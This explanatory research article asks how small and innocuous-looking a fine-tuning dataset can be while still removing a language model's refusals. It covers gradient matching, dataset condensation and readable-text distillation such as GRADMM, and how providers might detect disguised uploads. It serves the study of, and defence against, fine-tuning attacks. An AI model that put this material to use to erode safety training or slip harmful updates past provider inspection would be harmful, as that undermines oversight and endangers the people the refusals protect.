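# How little innocuous-looking training data is needed to reproduce a harmful update

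## What does it mean to reproduce a harmful update?

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training for a neural network. The developer of a large language model first trains it on a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it to follow instructions and refuse requests for dangerous help. Anyone who can train the model again can change that behaviour. If the new data consist of harmful requests with compliant answers, the model may stop refusing. A small set of harmless-looking examples might produce the same change. Whether it can, and how small the set can be, depends on what "the same change", "small" and "harmless-looking" mean.

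### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, using billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training example pairs an input, such as a user's question, with the reply the model should learn to give. The loss on that example measures how badly the model predicted the reply. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the standard definition, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right reply:

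$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the input and y for the reply. With logarithms to base 2, a reply the model gave probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a reply with probability 1/8 has a loss of three.

The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, write one such step as

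$$w_{k+1} = w_k - h_k \cdot \frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{x \in B_k} \nabla_w f(w_k; x)$$

where w is the weights, f the loss, B the batch of examples for that step and h the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. A full pass through the dataset is an epoch. The update is the total change in the weights from the first step to the last, and it is a harmful update if the model afterwards does harmful things that it previously refused or did not do.

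Real fine-tuning jobs vary widely in size. The sample job in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide uses ten examples about the weather, ten epochs and a batch size of one, for a total of 100 steps. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on 14,624 ordinary question-and-answer pairs for five epochs in batches of 64, or roughly 1,140 steps.

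Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight of a model, takes a lot of memory when the model is large. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* writes this as W′ = W + γBA, where W is an original weight matrix, B and A are thin matrices, and γ is a constant. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. The smallest such correction to it, one column times one row, needs 8,192. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters on GPT-3. Thinking Machines found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

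A fine-tuning service trains a model for customers but keeps the weights and the training code, and it decides whether to release the result. The customer uploads prompts with the desired replies (OpenAI asks for at least ten) and picks a few settings. OpenAI's *Jobs* reference page lists the base model, the training method, the number of epochs, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini this way and could not tell what the underlying training method was. OpenAI closed its platform to first-time customers in May 2026 and is winding it down, but the arrangement is not specific to OpenAI. *Antibody* (2026) describes the same general setup, in which a user submits a dataset, the provider has full control of the training, and the user gets the finished model.

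Attackers have a reason to disguise their training data when someone else runs the training and can inspect it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) considers attackers who hold a model's weights and so choose the data, the objective and the number of steps. Nobody inspects their examples, so they have no reason to make them look innocent. A customer of a fine-tuning service controls only the uploaded data and a few numerical settings, and the provider can look at both.

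### Same weights, same direction, same behaviour

In the strictest sense, a second dataset reproduces an update if it leads to the same final weights. Donoway and colleagues describe a setting where this happens. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of a model, the same inputs and the same training algorithm. The sender transmits only the replies, each encoded using the model's current predictions. The receiver decodes each reply and trains on it exactly as the sender did, so both end up with identical weights. The length of the message is the sum of the model's losses on the replies as training proceeds, so replies that the model already predicts well add almost nothing to it. A dataset can therefore serve as a compact description of an update, for one particular starting model and training algorithm.

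Reproducing an update with *different* data is much harder. Researchers have studied this as data forging, in which someone claims to have trained without a certain record and builds substitute data to back the claim. The usual technique is gradient matching, which means finding data whose gradient lies within a small tolerance ε of the original's. Dixit and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the volume of data points that meet this condition shrinks like ε to the power (d − r)/2, where d is the dimension of a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 10, tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks that bound 100,000-fold. A forger may still reach such rare points by searching for them instead of drawing at random, and the same paper grants that forging is algorithmically feasible, but the points found should be atypical. *Towards a Re-evaluation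 of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for one-layer networks. Distinct batches can give the same gradient if the data may take any values, but finding such a batch within the permitted kind of data was computationally infeasible. Neither result is about text and large language models, so they suggest that forging would be difficult there but don't prove it.

Requiring exact weights would also rule out the original data, because retraining on it with a new random seed produces different final weights. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data with five random seeds, and in the most extreme case the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Some of that spread comes from randomness in generating the answers.

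A looser standard asks only that the weights move in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two updates u and v:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

In a model with only two weights, the harmful update might be (3, 4) and a candidate dataset might produce (8, 6). The dot product is 3·8 + 4·6 = 48 and the lengths are 5 and 10, so the cosine is 48/50 = 0.96. The two updates point in nearly the same direction, even though the second is twice as long. An update of (−4, 3), at a right angle to the harmful one, would have a cosine of 0, and (−3, −4), which points the opposite way, would have a cosine of −1. With millions of weights, two random directions almost always have a cosine very close to 0, so even a modest positive value can indicate a real resemblance.

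It is less clear how similarity in direction relates to behaviour. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) took the update that safety training had produced in five Llama and Qwen models and extracted its main directions. They then fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each new update that lay along those directions. This part raised maths scores after maths training, and harmfulness after harmful training, more than an equally large part along random directions did. When they compared useful, harmful and safety updates in pairs, the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair. They found no direction that was specific to safety. A high cosine similarity with a known harmful update is therefore a reason to suspect that an update is harmful, but does little to establish it.

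The loosest standard, and the easiest to meet, requires only the same behaviour on test requests. This is commonly measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Fraser and colleagues, for instance, used a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. Identical weights guarantee identical behaviour, apart from randomness in generating text, but the reverse does not hold. A vast range of different weights would give the same attack success rate, so an attacker can match that one number without getting all seven billion weights of a seven-billion-parameter model right.

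There is direct evidence that different weights can produce similar behaviour. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave very different structure in the weight matrices. Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA adds strong "intruder" directions that resemble none in the pretrained model. Different harmful datasets can also produce similar changes in a model. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of harmful example makes a model misbehave on unrelated requests. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three such fine-tunes of one small model, trained independently, and ranked the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) by their part in the misbehaviour. Three of the top five locations were the same in all three fine-tunes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses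 Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights identified from one harmful domain and found that this often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. Together, the two studies suggest that separate datasets can lead to similar behaviour through partly shared mechanisms, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to detect the result without knowing the data.

Behaviour is also the standard that matters for harm, because the model's output is what reaches a victim. But a model that complies after losing its fluency is no use to an attacker, and *A Few Steps Further* does not count it as a success. An answer can also comply without being harmful. Fraser and colleagues saw one fine-tuned model respond to a request for insults with a bland remark about the economy. The benchmark's automatic judge still marked the response as compliance.

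### How much is "little"?

A dataset may be small in distinct examples, in tokens, or as a share of all the training data, and being small by one measure doesn't make it small by the others. Fraser and colleagues trimmed one of their two datasets so that both had 14,624 pairs. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini cost $37.95 on one and $17.42 on the other, because the service charges by the token and the first had longer replies. A dataset with very few examples could therefore still contain a lot of text.

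The share of planted examples matters because a customer can hide a few of them among many ordinary ones. Fifty planted examples make up all of a 50-example upload but only 0.5% of a 10,000-example one. Some papers instead give the poisoning ratio, which is the number of planted examples divided by the number of clean ones. The gap between the two figures widens as the share grows. When 20% of the examples are planted, the poisoning ratio is 25%.

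Repetition complicates the count further, since training on ten examples for ten epochs gives the model a hundred exposures. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) addresses this by comparing attacks separately by number of unique examples, number of steps, and steps multiplied by batch size. Most papers report fewer of these measures, so "only 100 examples" may mean different amounts of training in different papers.

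### Innocuous to whom?

"Innocuous-looking" has a meaning only once we name the check that the text must pass, which might be a keyword list, a moderation classifier or a human reader who goes through the examples one at a time. Two reasonable checks can give different results for the same text. O'Brien and colleagues screened training documents for dangerous biology with a keyword list, then ran the flagged documents through a trained classifier. In the last phase of training data, the list flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier upheld the removal of 4.96%, so it cleared nearly half of the documents the list had flagged.

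Data that passes a check can still be harmful. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that non-toxic, seemingly benign examples can sometimes erode a model's safety training about as much as deliberate attacks do. An experiment by Fraser and colleagues suggests why reading the text is not enough to detect this. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary questions with human-written answers, and then on the same questions with answers the model itself had generated. The human-written answers weakened its refusals far more, though a reader would have had no reason to object to either set. The sets differed in how their answers related to what the model would have written anyway, which a reader cannot tell from the text.

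### Releasing an ability and teaching one

How much data an update needs depends heavily on whether the model can already do the harmful thing. Safety training usually teaches a model to decline without removing its knowledge, so weakening the refusals releases an ability the model already has. This is different from giving it knowledge it never had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, which makes already accessible behaviour more reliable, from creation, which extends what is accessible.

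Donoway and colleagues use a toy model to explain why release can take so little data. Suppose a model has 1,024 equally likely candidate rules for how to respond, and each gives a different reply to the same question. One example with the right reply identifies the right rule and removes all ten bits of uncertainty. The example only has to pick out a rule that is already among the candidates, and no single example would supply one that is missing.

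Experiments are consistent with this. *Bits That Count*, the companion study, found that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, and that a single example was sometimes enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Applying these findings to refusals is natural, but it is an inference, because the studies measured useful skills such as arithmetic and reading comprehension.

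Research on dangerous abilities supports the same conclusion. At OpenAI, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the open model gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology, with specially built data and web browsing, but it still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous biology from the pretraining data, so their models never learned it. Those models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing subject, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. This protection covers knowledge but probably not willingness to cause harm, since they also found that filtering out toxic text gave no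 consistent resistance to fine-tuning attacks.

A few innocuous-looking examples are therefore a plausible way to weaken refusals and a poor way to teach a model virology. Even the weaker possibility is a trade-off between how much data an attacker uses and how harmless the data must look. For a given model and training method, let C be the check that every example has to pass and τ the attack success rate that the attacker wants, with the model's general abilities intact. The quantity of interest is

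$$N(C, \tau) = \text{the size of the smallest dataset that passes } C \text{ and reaches } \tau$$

With no check, N is the number of openly harmful examples needed to reproduce the update, which is small for updates that remove refusals. A stricter check can only reduce the attacker's choice of datasets, so N stays the same or rises. If N rises slowly as the check gets stricter, a customer could hide a harmful update in a modest upload. Inspecting the data is a real defence if N rises steeply, or if no dataset can both pass a strict enough check and reproduce the update.

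## How can a small training set stand in for a large one?

Dataset condensation, also known as dataset distillation, means building a small synthetic dataset that trains a model about as well as a large real one. Computer vision researchers have worked on it for years, both to learn how compressible a training set is and to save storage and training time. They gave little thought to whether the data would pass inspection, so their results bear mainly on N with no check C in place.

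The idea goes back to *Dataset Distillation* (Wang et al., 2018), which used MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small pictures of handwritten digits, to make ten synthetic images, one per digit. A network trained on only those ten images classified 94% of test images correctly, compared with 99% for the same network trained on all 60,000.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Ordinary training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Condensation adjusts the data as well, using two nested loops. The inner loop trains a network on the current synthetic set S. The outer loop measures the trained network's loss on the real set R, calculates how that loss would change if each pixel in S became slightly brighter or darker, and alters the pixels to bring it down. Then the inner loop runs again on the altered set. As a formula:

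$$S^* = \arg\min_S L_R(\theta^S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^S = \arg\min_\theta L_S(\theta)$$

Here L_R and L_S are the average losses on the real and synthetic sets, and θ^S are the weights learned by training on S.

A model with one weight shows how this can work. Suppose the model predicts wx for an input x, and the real data all lie on the line y = 3x, so the best weight is 3. Training starts at w = 1 and takes one step with a learning rate of 0.5 on the loss ½(wx − y)². A single synthetic example with x = 1 and y = 5 moves w from 1 to 3, which is as good as training on the whole dataset. But the example isn't on the line, so it would look like a mistake to anyone who knew the real data. It also works only for this starting point and this number of steps. The same step from w = 2 overshoots to 3.5, and a second step from w = 3 moves w to 4.

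Real networks depend on the starting point in the same way. Wang and colleagues first made images for a network whose starting weights they knew, many of which looked like random noise. They then made images for unknown random starting weights by averaging the outer loop over many random starts. These images showed recognisable features of each class but gave lower accuracy. With 100 images, accuracy on MNIST was 96.6% for the known start and 79.5% for unknown ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 54.0% and 36.8%, compared with about 80% for training on the full set.

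### Matching one step

The outer loop is expensive, because it has to differentiate through every step of the inner one. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, avoided this by comparing gradients instead of finished networks. If the synthetic and real sets give the same gradient at the current weights, then one training step on either set moves the weights to the same place. Their objective is

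$$\min_S \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D\big(\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta_t),\, \nabla_\theta L_R(\theta_t)\big)\right]$$

where θ₀ is a random set of starting weights, θ_t is the weights after t rounds of training on S, and D measures how far apart the two gradients are. For D they used cosine similarity, split up by the parts of the network:

$$D(A, B) = \sum_{l}\sum_{i}\left(1 - \frac{A_{li} \cdot B_{li}}{\|A_{li}\|\,\|B_{li}\|}\right)$$

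A and B are the two gradients, and A_li is the part of A for the weights feeding output i of layer l. Each term is 0 when the corresponding parts of A and B point the same way, whatever their lengths, so a synthetic set can match perfectly by this measure and still move the weights too far or not far enough.

The procedure starts from a network with random weights. For one class at a time, it takes a batch of real images and the synthetic images of that class, computes the gradient from each, and changes the synthetic pixels to bring the two gradients closer. Once it has done this for every class, it trains the network briefly on the updated synthetic set and repeats the comparison at the new weights. After enough rounds, it starts again with fresh random weights so that the images don't become specific to one starting point. The labels stay fixed because Zhao and colleagues thought it too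 difficult to optimise images and labels together, since the right content for an image depends on its label and vice versa.

### Matching many steps

Gradient matching compares directions at many points, but only at weights reached by training on the synthetic set. It doesn't measure how far those weights have drifted from where training on the real data would have taken them. In the one-weight model, the synthetic example and the real data give the same direction at w = 1. At w = 3, the real data give a gradient of zero, while the synthetic example still pushes the weight upwards. Small differences of this kind can add up over hundreds of steps.

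Trajectory matching deals with the drift directly. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, first trained many networks on the real data and saved the weights after every epoch. They then picked a saved point θ*_t at random, started a new network there, trained it for N steps on the synthetic images, and compared the result with where real training had got to after a much larger number of steps, M:

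$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N} - \theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_t - \theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}$$

The score is the squared distance between the two endpoints divided by the squared distance that real training covered. A synthetic set that left the weights where they started would score 1, and one that reproduced the real update exactly would score 0. The method adjusts the pixels to lower this score by differentiating through all N steps.

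Trajectory matching is about as close as the image literature comes to the stricter meanings of reproducing an update, since its target is a position in weight space and not only an accuracy. To check that drift was the problem, Cazenavette and colleagues chose target weights that were more and more steps of real training away, and measured how close each kind of synthetic set could bring a network to them. Images made by a single-step method fell further short as the targets moved away, while images made by trajectory matching came much closer. Trajectory matching requires extra computation because it needs a stock of networks already trained on the real data. For CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, training 200 of these networks took eight hours on one graphics processor.

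### How small the sets became

On CIFAR-10, both methods did far better than training on the same number of randomly chosen real images. Zhao and colleagues measured this random baseline. All figures below are for the same small convolutional network.

| Training set (test accuracy, %) | 1 image per class | 10 per class | 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 14.4 | 26.0 | 43.4 |
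| Gradient matching, Zhao and colleagues | 28.3 | 44.9 | 53.9 |
| Trajectory matching, Cazenavette and colleagues | 46.3 | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| All 50,000 images | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |

Training on 500 synthetic images, 1% of the original number, therefore lowers accuracy by about 13 percentage points. The gap depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, where the digits vary little, gradient matching with 50 images per class reached 98.8%, compared with 99.6% for the full set. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, trajectory matching with 50 images per class reached 28.0%, compared with 37.6% for the full set.

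Progress on the much larger ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, is harder to judge. *Accelerating Large-Scale Dataset Distillation via Exploration-Exploitation Optimization* (2026) reports 50% accuracy with ten images per class and 58.9% with fifty. But *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (Mittal, Mehra and Kimball, 2026) compared seven recent condensation methods with four ways of choosing real images, using identical training, and found that the real images generally did as well or better. With ten images per class and ordinary labels, ResNet-18, a standard network, reached 15.6% accuracy when trained on the best synthetic set, 18.9% on the best selected set and 9.3% on random real images. Synthetic images kept an advantage only on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and mostly at the smaller size.

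The results are much stronger when the network has already been trained on images. In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) froze large vision models that had learned from images without human labels, and trained only a final linear layer to classify their outputs. They used gradient matching on that layer alone. With DINO-v2, training on one synthetic image per class gave 75.0% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, compared with 83.0% for the full 1.3 million images. One random real image per class already gave 50.3%.

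Xia, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching*, worked out why one image can be enough here. The linear layer starts with small random weights, so at first it gives each of the C classes a probability of about 1/C. The gradient for the weights of class c then reduces to

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_c} \approx \frac{C-1}{C^2}\left(\bar\phi_{\text{other}} - \bar\phi_c\right)$$

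where φ̄_c is the average of the frozen model's outputs over images of class c, and φ̄_other is the average over all other images. However many photographs the dataset holds, only 1,000 class averages enter this gradient. A single image can stand in for a class if the frozen model's output on it equals the class average. The final layer is simple enough that Peng and Li (2026), in *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models*, could skip the inner training loop and calculate its result with a formula, which made the optimisation about 14 times faster in one test. No such shortcut exists for fine-tuning that changes weights deep inside a network, as LoRA and full fine-tuning do.

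### What the compression relies on

A small training set works much better when the starting network is known, and better still when that network is already good. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took AlexNet, already trained to classify ImageNet, and adapted it to new tasks with one synthetic image per class. On a standard set of everyday objects, it reached 70.75% accuracy, compared with 75.57% after fine-tuning on the full dataset and 19.41% with one random real image per class. On 200 species of birds, the corresponding figures were 38.76%, 41.21% and 7.11%. The tiny dataset recovered most of the benefit of fine-tuning on the large one. This fits the difference between releasing an ability and teaching one, since the synthetic images only had to redirect features that AlexNet already had.

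Continuous pixels also help make the images effective. Each image consists of thousands of numbers that the optimiser can change by any amount, so it can follow the gradient of the matching loss in small steps. The result need not look like a photograph. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann found that optimising raw pixels filled the images with high-frequency patterns, and that building each image from coarse to fine resolution made it look much more natural.

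The tasks are also narrow. A classifier chooses among 10 or 1,000 answers, and the test images come from the same source as the training data, so a synthetic set needs little information beyond where the boundaries between those classes lie.

Many of the best figures also depend on soft labels. An ordinary, or hard, label names one class, such as "German shepherd". A soft label gives a probability for every class, so it also shows that the picture looks somewhat like a brown bear and not at all like a teapot. These probabilities usually come from a network trained on the full dataset. *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019) optimised soft labels together with the images, and reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 images and known starting weights, six percentage points more than Wang and colleagues had with hard labels.

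It is therefore unclear how much the images themselves contribute. Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, took ten random real images per class from ImageNet-1K and changed only the labels. Accuracy rose from 3.9% with hard labels to 23.9% with soft ones. SRe²L, then the only leading condensation method that could handle ImageNet-1K at full resolution, reached 21.3% with synthetic images and its own soft labels. Mittal and colleagues found the same thing with newer methods. When they used soft labels from one trained network, the best synthetic set reached 46.0%, the best selected set 46.9% and random images 44.6%. Much of the apparent compression of the images is information that a fully trained network supplies through the labels.

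Soft labels are only part of the explanation. On CIFAR-10 with one image per class, Qin and colleagues found that the best condensation method scored 53.2%, while random images with soft labels scored only 21.1%. The early gradient-matching and trajectory-matching results in the table used hard labels. Carefully optimised examples seem to matter most when the set is tiny and the task is small, which is also the case of most interest for a harmful update.

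### Transfer to other architectures

Someone who builds a condensed set may not have the network that will later train on it. On easy tasks, this may not matter much. Zhao and colleagues used a small convolutional network to make one image per MNIST digit, and a network of the same type trained on those images reached 91.7% accuracy. Trained on the same images, ResNet-18 reached 90.0% and VGG, another convolutional design, reached 83.4%. But images made with a plain fully connected network brought the convolutional network to only 63.9%.

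Losses were larger on CIFAR-10. Ten trajectory-matched images per class gave 64.3% accuracy on the type of network that Cazenavette and colleagues had used to make them, but 50.3% on VGG, 46.4% on a ResNet and 34.2% on AlexNet. The researchers concluded that the images did not seem to be overfitted to one architecture, partly because rival methods mostly did worse on the same networks, but a fall of 14 to 30 points is still large. *CAFE* (2022) offers an explanation for such losses in gradient matching. Late in training, only a few examples produce large gradients, so the synthetic set comes to imitate those examples, and they are mostly different for different architectures.

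Condensed images transfer better between pre-trained models, but this depends on how they are made. A linear layer trained on top of EVA-02 reached 65.4% accuracy on ImageNet-1K with images that Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann made using DINO-v2, compared with 70.3% with images made using EVA-02 itself. The worst result was for MoCo-v3, which reached 39.5% with images made using CLIP, compared with 63.2% with images made using MoCo-v3 itself. Transfer was better between models that agreed about which images resemble each other. It also depended on random cropping, flipping and noise during condensation. Without these, average accuracy on models other than the one used to make the images fell from 77.8% to 33.3% on a 100-class version of the task.

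### From images to fine-tuning a language model

These experiments suggest that the size of an ordinary text fine-tuning dataset is a poor guide to the smallest number of examples that could produce a similar change in behaviour, at least for someone who knows the starting weights. Fine-tuning has several of the features that made condensation work well: the model is already capable, its weights are fixed in advance, and a change such as weaker refusals is narrow compared with learning a language. The targeted change can also be harmful. Wang and colleagues made synthetic images that caused a well-trained classifier to mistake one class for another after a single training step, while it stayed accurate on the other classes. The images also worked on networks that weren't used to make them.

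Even if a few examples can replace a large training set, it doesn't follow that they could look innocuous. A condensed image of a truck still carries the label "truck", so the small set is openly about the same task as the large one. For a language model, the direct counterpart would be a few harmful requests with compliant answers, and a moderation classifier that rejected the large set would probably reject the small one too.

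A customer of a fine-tuning service also lacks much of what made the image results possible. The weights of a closed model are secret, so the customer would have to build the data on another model and hope that it transfers. Uploaded replies are hard labels, with one definite token at each position, rather than the probabilities that improved many of the image results. Wang and colleagues optimised a learning rate along with their images, whereas a customer can typically choose at most a multiplier for it.

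Text is hard to condense because a token cannot change by a small amount the way a pixel can. Researchers have found ways around this for some tasks, but *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of this work was on classification, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and that nobody had condensed text using a model with more than 1.5 billion parameters. Refusal training, by contrast, governs open-ended replies, often in far larger models.

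## Can condensed training data be written as readable text?

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in pretraining, and computes with those lists. Embeddings are continuous, so the methods for condensing images work on them almost unchanged. Converting the result into text is harder. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens corresponds to 50,000 isolated points in a space of many dimensions, and an optimised embedding almost always falls between those points, so it matches no token.

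Optimised embeddings can be turned into text by replacing each one with the nearest real token, but small rounding errors can add up to a complete failure. Suppose a sequence of three tokens needs embeddings that sum to 1, and the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1. An optimiser that starts all three positions at the same value settles on 1/3 for each. Every 1/3 rounds to 0, so the sum is 0. The sequence 1, 0, 0 has the required sum, but rounding one position at a time cannot find it. Trying every sequence is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens.

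In *DiLM*, Maekawa, Kosugi and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy is lost when each condensed embedding is rounded to the nearest token. They used an earlier method to condense SST-2, a set of 67,300 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, into five sequences of embeddings per class. BERT, a small language model, reached 89.6% accuracy when trained on these embeddings, compared with 92.7% for the full dataset. After rounding, accuracy fell to 50.2%, no better than guessing.

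DiLM was the first method to produce condensed data as text. Gradient descent can't adjust text directly because text is discrete, so DiLM trains a language model, GPT-2, to write the examples. BERT supplies the gradient of each example, and DiLM averages these gradients, giving more weight to examples that GPT-2 was more likely to write. The matching loss therefore depends smoothly on GPT-2's weights, and training makes GPT-2 more likely to write useful examples. BERT reached 72.5% on SST-2 with five DiLM examples per class and 80.3% with twenty, compared with 70.8% and 79.8% for carefully chosen real sentences. DiLM's text did slightly better than real text and about 17 points worse than embeddings, though some of that gap is due to the soft labels and tuned learning rates that came with the embeddings.

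### Matching gradients under a vocabulary constraint

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, went back to optimising the text itself, with a method called GRADMM. It looks for a set of synthetic examples X whose gradient points the same way as the gradient of the real data, under two constraints:

$$\min_{X}\; 1-\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(X),\, \nabla_\theta L(D_{\text{real}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_j \in E, \;\; \text{ppl}(X) \le P$$

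The first constraint requires every embedding x_j to belong to E, the set of embeddings of real tokens. The second limits perplexity to at most P. Perplexity is high when a language model gives low probability to the tokens that occur, so a jumble of unrelated words has higher perplexity than fluent text. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token.

GRADMM handles the first constraint with a standard technique, the alternating direction method of multipliers. It keeps two copies of the data, a free copy X that may take any values and a copy Z made only of real tokens, together with a running record Λ of how far apart they are. Each round updates all three:

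$$X \leftarrow \arg\min_X\, f(X) + \frac{\rho}{2}\left\|X - Z + \frac{\Lambda}{\rho}\right\|^2, \qquad Z \leftarrow \text{Proj}\left(X + \frac{\Lambda}{\rho}\right), \qquad \Lambda \leftarrow \Lambda + \rho\,(X - Z)$$

Here f is the gradient mismatch and ρ sets how strongly the two copies, X and Z, are pulled together. The first update improves the gradient match while keeping X close to Z. The second moves Z to nearby real tokens. The third adds the remaining gap to the record, so a gap that persists pulls X more strongly each round. The vocabulary therefore constrains the optimisation throughout, whereas simple rounding applies that constraint only at the end.

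To keep the text readable, GRADMM fills in Z from left to right. At each position, it takes the language model's 200 most probable next tokens and picks the one closest to the optimised embedding. This makes the sentence roughly grammatical but often rules out the token that would have matched the gradient best.

Nguyen and colleagues tested GRADMM on three main tasks using Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. In each task, the model labels a short text as positive or negative.

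| Training set (test accuracy, %) | SST-2 | Tweet emotions | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 69.6 | 43.7 | 65.8 |
| 5 random real examples | 52.9 | 56.2 | 70.4 |
| 5 GRADMM examples | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.2 |
| 100 random real examples | 88.8 | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| 100 GRADMM examples | 89.7 | 86.5 | 85.0 |
| 1,000 random real examples | 91.3 | 96.1 | 88.1 |

Five synthetic sentences did far better than five random real ones, and nearly as well as a hundred synthetic ones. Each training run had 200 steps with a batch size of 16, so a run on five sentences repeated each one about 640 times. The advantage over real text shrank as the sets grew, to about one percentage point with 100 examples on the two film-review tasks.

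These results are better evidence for efficient elicitation than for precise control. A pretrained model already distinguishes favourable reviews from unfavourable ones well, and fine-tuning mostly has to make it output this distinction as a label. That doesn't seem to need an accurate gradient. To protect the privacy of the real data, Nguyen and colleagues tested a version that added noise to the gradient the synthetic text had to match, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points.

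The sentences GRADMM generated with Phi-1.5 also worked for training other models. Twenty of them brought Llama-3.2-1B to 89.4% on SST-2 and OPT-1.3B to 87.0%. But twenty random real sentences brought the same models to 88.4% and 88.7%, so much of this transfer may come from the sentences being labelled film reviews.

### What readability costs

GRADMM comes with a mathematical guarantee that training on the synthetic text stays close to training on the real data. Let ε be the length of the difference between the two gradients before fine-tuning, β a limit on how fast either gradient can change as the weights move, and δ the distance that the weights travel. The difference between the gradients at any later step is then at most

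$$2\beta\delta + \varepsilon$$

Over a distance δ, each gradient can change by at most βδ, and in the worst case the two gradients change in opposite directions. Nguyen and colleagues use this to derive a limit on the difference between the losses. If the loss is also strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), they get a limit on the distance between the final weights.

The loss of a large language model isn't bowl-shaped, so the statement about final weights is at best a local approximation. The guarantee also takes ε as given. It implies a similar result if the text matches the gradient closely, but doesn't show that any readable text can match it that closely.

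In practice the match was loose. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the length of the difference between the real and synthetic gradients as a fraction of the real gradient's length, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the error from a synthetic gradient of zero. The plotted errors ran from about 0.25 to 0.6 for the last layer, the only one GRADMM tried to match, and from about 0.4 to 0.8 for the whole model. GRADMM's text fell in the lower part of these ranges, and ordinary reviews that a language model wrote on request fell in the upper part. An error of 0.6 still guarantees a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so even the ordinary reviews pushed the last layer in broadly the right direction. Most of the agreement comes from the text being about the same task, and optimisation adds to it.

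Projecting the examples to readable text also ruined many of them. Some had words that fitted the opposite label, and others no longer matched the gradient well. Nguyen and colleagues generated 200 examples for SST-2, removed 31 with the wrong label, kept the 100 with the closest gradient match, and dropped another 32 to balance the two classes. Accuracy rose from 88.1% with all 200 to 90.0% with the remaining 68. Generating the examples took two hours on one high-end graphics processor.

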